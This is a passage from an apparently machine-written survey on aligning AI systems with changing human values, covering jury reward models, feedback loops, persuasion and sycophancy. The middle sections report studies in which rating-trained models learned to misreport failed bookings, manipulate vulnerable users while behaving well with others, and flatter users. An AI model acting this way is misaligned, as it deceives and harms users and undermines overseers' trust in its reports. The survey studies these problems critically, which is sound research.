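| Should the husband be the head of a lifelong marriage? | Yes, as a king governs his realm | Yes, but he should listen before he decides |
| Should the state punish witches? | Yes | Yes (the same answer) |

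Borda and Copeland chose compromises on the first two questions, while the other rules chose answers with a firm bloc of supporters. The choice of rule therefore matters most when the jury is diverse, as a jury is meant to be. The experiment used only three questions and one mixture of centuries, so it can't show how often the rules would pick different answers in practice.

It also can't show that the method follows real changes in values. Freedman acknowledges that the winner in a cohort with similar members largely follows from how the cohort was specified. The simulated 20th-century jury favoured punishing witches under all four rules, which suggests that the specification is wrong. Real people of that century could care about purity and authority and still oppose witch trials, because they did not believe in witchcraft. The six functions describe moral concerns but not such beliefs.

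### How far the jury can fall behind

For regular use, Freedman suggests a *sliding-window jury*. The developer recruits the same number of people in each period and drops jurors recruited more than ω periods ago, where ω is fixed. Freedman proves a limit on how far such a jury can differ from the current population.

Doubling all of a juror's weights leaves the juror's ranking unchanged, so the proof uses only the direction of the weights. The distance between two directions runs from 0, when they are identical, to 2, when they are opposite. The distance between a jury and a population is the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the jurors' directions to reproduce the population's. It satisfies

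tracking error ≤ estimation error + sampling error + staleness

*Estimation error* is the average distance between the jurors' fitted and true directions, and unstable answers increase it. *Sampling error* arises because a limited number of jurors never matches the population they came from exactly. *Staleness* arises because some jurors joined before the latest changes. If the population moves by at most δ in each period,

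staleness ≤ (ω − 1) × δ / 2

With a window of five periods and drift of at most 0.02 per period, jurors from the current period are not out of date. Those from the four earlier periods are out of date by at most 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08. The average over all five groups is at most 0.04, which matches the formula.

A shorter window reduces staleness but leaves fewer jurors. Freedman expects sampling error to shrink slowly as the jury grows. With six scoring functions, halving the error would take roughly 32 times as many jurors. Extending the window from one period to five would give five times as many jurors but cut the error by only about 28 per cent, so older jurors are worth keeping only if values change slowly.

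The bound holds whether people change their minds or people join and leave the population, because both move the distribution of values. But the developer has to know the maximum drift, and a sudden event can cause more drift than that. If values were stable and then moved by 0.3 in the latest period, four fifths of the jurors would predate the change, and staleness could reach 0.24.

### Values that the fixed functions cannot express

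The bound also leaves out any part of people's preferences that the fixed functions cannot represent, so failing to capture a new kind of value does not count as an error.

Tzeng and Dignum mention growing concern about the environment as a change AI systems may have to adapt to. Suppose one reply to a travel question recommends a train, another recommends a flight, and the two score equally on each of Freedman's six functions. A new participant strongly prefers the train because of its lower emissions. As with the newcomer who wanted religious replies earlier, no choice of weights can represent this preference. Even with no estimation error, sampling error or staleness, this participant's juror would vote as if the two replies were equally good.

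Reusing the original questions makes the problem hard to notice. If none of them involves emissions, the new participants' weights will predict their answers well, and the developer will conclude that the jury is up to date. To detect the gap, the developer has to add current questions and repeat some of them. The same check can reveal a missing scoring function for a single newcomer. If the functions are out of date, the developer has to learn new ones from a large dataset, which the method was meant to avoid.

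The fixed functions also weaken an advantage Freedman hopes for. A jury might be harder for a language model to exploit than a single reward model, since the language model would have to get undeserved high scores from many jurors at once. But all the jurors combine the same few functions, so if one function overrates confident language, so will every juror who gives that function a positive weight.

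### Tasks that people can no longer judge

Updating a jury requires participants who can tell which answer they prefer. As AI systems take on tasks beyond human ability, people may be unable to judge a finished solution. One proposal is to have weaker AI systems help train stronger ones, but this removes people from the process, so later changes in their values no longer affect it.

Mai, Kaczér and colleagues (2025), in *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values*, propose dividing such tasks into parts that are still simple enough to judge:

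1. The developer regularly retrains an AI system of about human ability on people's current judgments.
2. A more capable system, the planner, splits a difficult task into smaller ones.
3. The human-level system solves each part and scores how well the solution fits people's values.
4. The planner combines the parts, and a separate program checks whether the complete solution is correct.
5. Reinforcement learning rewards the planner for a correct result and for the scores of the parts.

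When values change, the developer updates the human-level system, and its new judgments then affect the planner's training. The proposal depends on the hypothesis that a planner trained on acceptable parts will also combine them acceptably, which Mai and colleagues call *part-to-complete generalisation*.

One example is an AI agent that has to book a restaurant for a group. It must ask each person for their preferences, find a restaurant that suits everyone, and book a table. Each step is harmless, but if the agent books every restaurant that anyone likes before it looks for one that suits them all, it makes many needless reservations.

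Mai and colleagues suggest limiting how a planner may combine parts, for instance by forbidding one repeated step inside another, which would have prevented the extra bookings. They also recommend parts that are about as hard as a person can handle, because very simple parts leave more of the difficulty in combining them. The human-level system could also judge a summary of the complete solution. They present this as a research plan and have not tested it.

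Changing values are harder to keep up with when the new value concerns a whole plan rather than its individual decisions. Suppose a planner schedules 10,000 hospital appointments and the human-level system judges them one at a time. People then come to care more about equal access for different districts. Each appointment may still look reasonable even if one district gets hardly any, so retraining the human-level system would change none of its scores. A summary from the planner could reveal the problem, but only if it listed appointments by district, and a planner trained before the change in values would not have learned to include that breakdown.

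## When the AI system causes the change in values

An AI system can change the values it is supposed to follow. If conversations with a model alter what people want, a model retrained on their latest judgments partly learns the effects of the previous model. Rewarding a system for satisfying current preferences also creates a perverse incentive to shift people's preferences toward ones that are easier to satisfy.

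Suppose a news assistant sends a user one item a day, which the user rates out of 10. At first the user gives careful analysis a 6 and celebrity gossip a 3. But one day of gossip gives the user a taste for it, and from then on they rate gossip 10 and analysis 2. Over two days, analysis earns 12 points and gossip earns 13 (3 + 10). Over ten days, the totals are 60 and 93. A training program that adds up the ratings will therefore favour changing the user's taste over serving it. It can find the higher total by trial and error, without anyone intending this.

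### Which version of the person should judge?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give this problem a formal treatment. In a standard Markov decision process, a system takes an action, the state of the world changes, and a fixed reward function scores the step. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can now change θ as well as the world, and each θ has its own reward function:

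total reward = sum over steps t of R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_t+1)

Here s_t is the state of the world and a_t the system's action. The developer has to decide which θ to use at each step, and the choice can reverse the verdict. In the news example, the totals are:

| Whose preferences count | Two analyses | Two gossip items |
|---|---|---|
| The user's initial preferences | 12 | 6 |
| The user's current preferences on each day | 12 | 13 |
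| The user's final preferences | 12 | 20 |

Only the initial preferences favour analysis, but relying on them leads to bad choices in other cases. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. By his initial preferences, an AI assistant should push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would then rate every further step at −10. Similarly, a therapy chatbot that learned a user's preferences while he endorsed unhealthy thoughts would go on encouraging those thoughts.

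Scoring each step by the user's current preferences fails in the case of Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. Showing him the first one scores -100, but it turns him into a believer, so each later one scores +100. If leaving him alone scores 0, converting him has the higher total by the third step. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks score content in roughly this way. Standard RLHF is closer to scoring by final preferences, because people judge an answer after reading it. Final preferences justify converting Bob even over a single step, because his original objection never counts.

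Planning only one step ahead removes some of these incentives. The news assistant would then compare 6 with 3 and send the analysis. But one-step planning also creates other incentives. Clickbait pleases people today and loses their trust later, and a system that plans one step ahead ignores the later loss. Carroll and colleagues compared eight standards and found that each either allowed undesirable influence or was so cautious that doing nothing was often the only acceptable policy.

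### From people to models and back

The problem grows when models learn from people, people learn from models, and developers retrain the models on the result. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) measured one cycle of this loop. Fifty people glanced at sets of 12 faces and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time. A neural network trained on their answers gave that answer 65 per cent of the time.

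New participants then gave their own answer to each set before seeing the network's. They answered "more sad" 50 per cent of the time before interacting with the network, 56 per cent while interacting with it, and 61 per cent by the last block of trials. The bias did not grow when people took the network's place in the chain.

The network exaggerated the bias because its training labels were noisy. It reproduced a bias of three percentage points when trained on otherwise accurate labels, but when the labels were random with the same bias, it answered "more sad" every time because that was its best guess. Similarly, a language model trained to give the highest-scoring answer could turn a slight majority taste into its only answer. But judging faces has right answers, and people who worked with an accurate system got better at it.

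Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, argue that such loops can fix a whole population on a false belief. In their model, N − 1 people and one AI system estimate an unknown number, and each person keeps collecting evidence. The AI system combines everyone's opinions, giving each a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the system's opinion a weight of λ₂. People treat that opinion as independent although it contains their own, so they count the same evidence twice. The group locks in a false value if

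(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 people and both weights at 0.1, the product is exactly 1 (100 × 0.1 × 0.1). One unit of confidence from each person adds 10 units to the system's confidence, and each person receives 1 unit back (10 × 0.1). If people raise their weight to 0.15, they receive 1.5 units, then 2.25, and this recycled confidence soon outweighs any new evidence. In 15 simulations just above the threshold, the group settled on a wrong value every time. Large populations do not automatically exceed the threshold, because people tend to trust a source less when it represents more people.

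The researchers also had 100 copies of a small GPT model exchange opinions with an "authority" that summarised all their responses. On each of four topics from a Reddit debating forum, the group's opinions ended near one extreme. This illustrates how lock-in could happen, but it is poor evidence about people, because the copies all share one model's tendencies and had instructions about how far to trust the authority.

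Qiu and colleagues found mixed evidence from real users. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages in WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations with GPT models over a year. Variety fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three dates when a new model version replaced an old one. Among the most active 1 per cent of users, all six measures pointed to a decline after updates, but only two were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. People may have used the new versions for different tasks, and they can write about fewer topics without their values becoming more alike.

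*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, a later theoretical paper by Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), studies the effects of many rounds of retraining. In each round, people choose among a model's outputs, the developer retrains the model on the chosen ones, and people's preferences drift towards whatever the new model tends to produce. If the developer uses no other data, an output with a large enough head start eventually displaces all the others.

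Selection can have this effect even if people's preferences don't change. Suppose a model gives secular and religious replies equally often, and people choose between two replies at a time, picking the secular one in 60 per cent of mixed pairs. Retraining on the chosen replies raises the secular share from 50 to 55 per cent, then to 60, and to 89 after ten rounds, though people would still pick the religious reply in 40 per cent of mixed pairs. If half of each round's training data comes from a fixed set with an equal split, the secular share settles at 55 per cent.

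Wei and colleagues prove that enough outside data leads to the same stable result from any starting point. Their conservative bound guarantees this only when user-chosen outputs make up less than a sixth of the data. They confirm the pattern in small image and text models, but the theory assumes that preferences drift towards a model's output, which would need to be tested in people.

### How far AI systems move people

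AI systems can change people's opinions when instructed to. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 British adults in which 19 models argued for assigned positions on 707 political issues. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points on a 100-point scale. In a follow-up to one experiment, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

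The researchers also trained a reward model to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind, then sent the highest-scoring of at least 12 candidate replies. This raised a small Llama model's persuasive effect from about 6 to 9 points. Reward modelling, which is used to fit models to people's preferences, can therefore also be used to change people's views. Methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

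Chatbots can also change people's moral judgments. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people rated the immorality of acts such as promoting a relative who performs badly. A chatbot with hidden instructions then tried to raise low ratings and lower high ones. On a nine-point scale, the low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and the high ones fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and both shifts lasted at least two weeks. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one. The sample is small, and extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people rate the same acts again. The researchers report analyses that rule out this explanation, but a chatbot that pushed ratings in a random direction would have been a better test.

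An AI system can change people's attitudes even without a conversation. In *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024) showed biased suggestions to people writing about social issues. In two experiments with 2,582 participants, participants' attitudes moved towards the AI system's position, and most were unaware of the influence.

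A model that isn't told to persuade has a weaker effect. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 Americans to advise people with real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when a partner wants to stay. Some first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which were told not to recommend anything, while others read a fixed AI-written text. Those who talked with a model gave personal interests more priority over social ones than the readers did, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point questionnaire scale. The difference had almost disappeared by the next task, which everyone did without AI. The researchers found no sign of the convergence in values that the lock-in hypothesis predicts, but with 50 people in each group they could have missed a modest change.

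The effects of deliberate persuasion can thus last for weeks, while those of a single neutral conversation seem brief. None of these experiments measures the effects of years of daily use.

### What training on approval produces

A developer can also create a manipulative model by accident. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) repeatedly trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users wanted to book a trip but the booking tool failed. Admitting this earned bad ratings, so the model learned to report that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of travelling. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage violence or drug use when users would reward it for doing so.

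When only 2 per cent of the users could be manipulated in this way, the model learned to recognise them from clues in their background and behaved properly with everyone else. Simulated users may be easier to manipulate than real people, but a small minority of real users who rate answers in this way would be enough to teach a model the behaviour.

The best-known real case is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw on 28 April. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several causes of this sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery), including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, the new signal weakened the main one, which had kept flattery in check.

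Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted a small user trial that had gone well. The trial relied largely on approval and usage, so it was unlikely to reveal a fault that users enjoyed. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. It had made several changes at once, so the case does not show how much the ratings alone contributed.

Flattery also changes the people who receive it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a flattering model made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it. Yet participants rated the flattering answers higher and were more willing to use the model again,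 so a developer who trains on such ratings rewards flattery.

### Changes people would endorse

One response is to let a system adapt to a change in someone's values only if that person would endorse the change, knowing how it came about. A rating looks the same whatever caused it. The news reader's 10 for gossip could reflect an interest they picked up from friends or one the assistant gave them. If the developer counts both, the assistant earns reward for changing people. Counting only endorsed changes removes most of that incentive and still lets people develop. Freezing everyone's values would remove it too, but *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) raises Freedman's concern that this could hold back a whole society.

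Carroll and colleagues propose a strict version, which they call unambiguous desirability. Every version of the person that could come about must judge the system at least as good as having no system:

expected reward with the system ≥ expected reward without it, for every θ

This often rules out too much. Suppose that without the assistant, the news reader would find items that both the original reader and the gossip lover rate 5, for a total of 10 over two days. The original reader gives two analyses a total of 12, but the gossip lover gives them only 4. The gossip lover gives two gossip items a total of 20, but the original reader gives them only 6. No mixture of analyses and gossip reaches 10 for both versions of the reader, so the developer would have to switch the assistant off, even though it could have served the original reader well.

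One objection is that all teaching changes values. If the assistant sent poems instead of gossip, a reader who found the first one dull might come to love poetry. The numbers could be identical, but most people would call it an education. Carroll and colleagues accept that the formal structure alone cannot always separate good influence from bad. A developer also has to consider whether the person asked to be taught and whether the claims that persuaded them were true. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the most persuasive instruction was to supply facts and evidence, but many of the extra claims this produced could be wrong, so offering reasons is not enough.

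A harder objection to answer is that a system can influence people into approving of its influence. Once Bob believes in conspiracy theories, he will approve of having been shown them, and retraining the system on his new judgments will only confirm the change. Asking people in advance avoids this problem but lets their earlier judgments overrule their later ones. Carroll and colleagues imagine a woman who tells her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it to order some. It is not obvious which request the assistant should follow.

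A randomised experiment can help separate the assistant's influence from other causes of a change in values. Suppose support for a view rises from 40 to 52 per cent among people randomly given an assistant, and from 40 to 46 per cent among people without one. The assistant then accounts for about six points of the rise. The developer can tell the first group how the assistant influenced them, present the opposing case, and ask again a month later. If the six points disappear, the earlier answers were a poor basis for training. If they remain, that is evidence that people endorse the change, though a sufficiently thorough influence would produce the same result.

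### Protecting the training data and the limits

Judgments from people who have had little contact with the system can serve as the outside data in Wei and colleagues' theory. But people who avoid AI differ from those who use it, so relying on them would skew the data further. It would be better to collect judgments from a random group that gets access later than everyone else, although its members would still read AI-written text and talk to users. Old judgments are the least affected by the system, but discounting comparisons by age, the simplest remedy for value drift, gives them the least weight.

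The outside data also largely determine where the system ends up. In the example with secular and religious replies, a fixed set of outside data containing 80 per cent secular replies would hold the model's share of secular replies at 83 per cent. A developer therefore has to choose this set as carefully as any other sample of a population.

Waiting before asking people for a judgment lets brief effects fade. Even a short wait would have removed most of the shift that Rahman and colleagues found, but Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up suggests that more than a third of the effect of deliberate persuasion would survive a month's wait. Waiting longer between rounds of training gives people time to notice a problem, but it doesn't change the loop's eventual result. With yearly instead of monthly retraining, the secular share would still reach 89 per cent, after ten years instead of ten months.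 Both delays also slow the system's response to changes that people endorse.

Limits on flattery should be ones that user feedback cannot alter. A penalty inside the reward is not enough, because other signals can outweigh it. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering reply 1 point below an honest one, while user ratings score it 2 points above. If the main signal carries 80 per cent of the weight and user ratings 20 per cent, the honest reply scores 0.4 points higher overall, but if the split is 60 to 40, the flattering reply scores 0.2 points higher. A written principle that excludes flattering replies whatever their ratings avoids this problem. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when user trials look good.

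Enforcing a limit is difficult, however. When Williams and colleagues used AI judges to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the model sometimes learned subtler manipulation. Mixing in safety examples did little to reduce the harm but improved scores on safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence. Forbidding false statements is not enough either. The trade publication PPC Land reports that agreeable chatbots in a February 2026 simulation by an MIT-led team could lead even perfectly rational users into false beliefs despite factual guardrails.

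Developers can also reduce double counting by recording where opinions came from. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) tested this in simulations where AI-written reports came back through people who added no evidence. Models trained to take account of a report's origin had 65 to 91 per cent less drift and related error. For preference data, a developer could record whether people had discussed the topic with the model before they judged its answers. This would show which judgments to check before using them for training, though not whether people endorse the model's influence.
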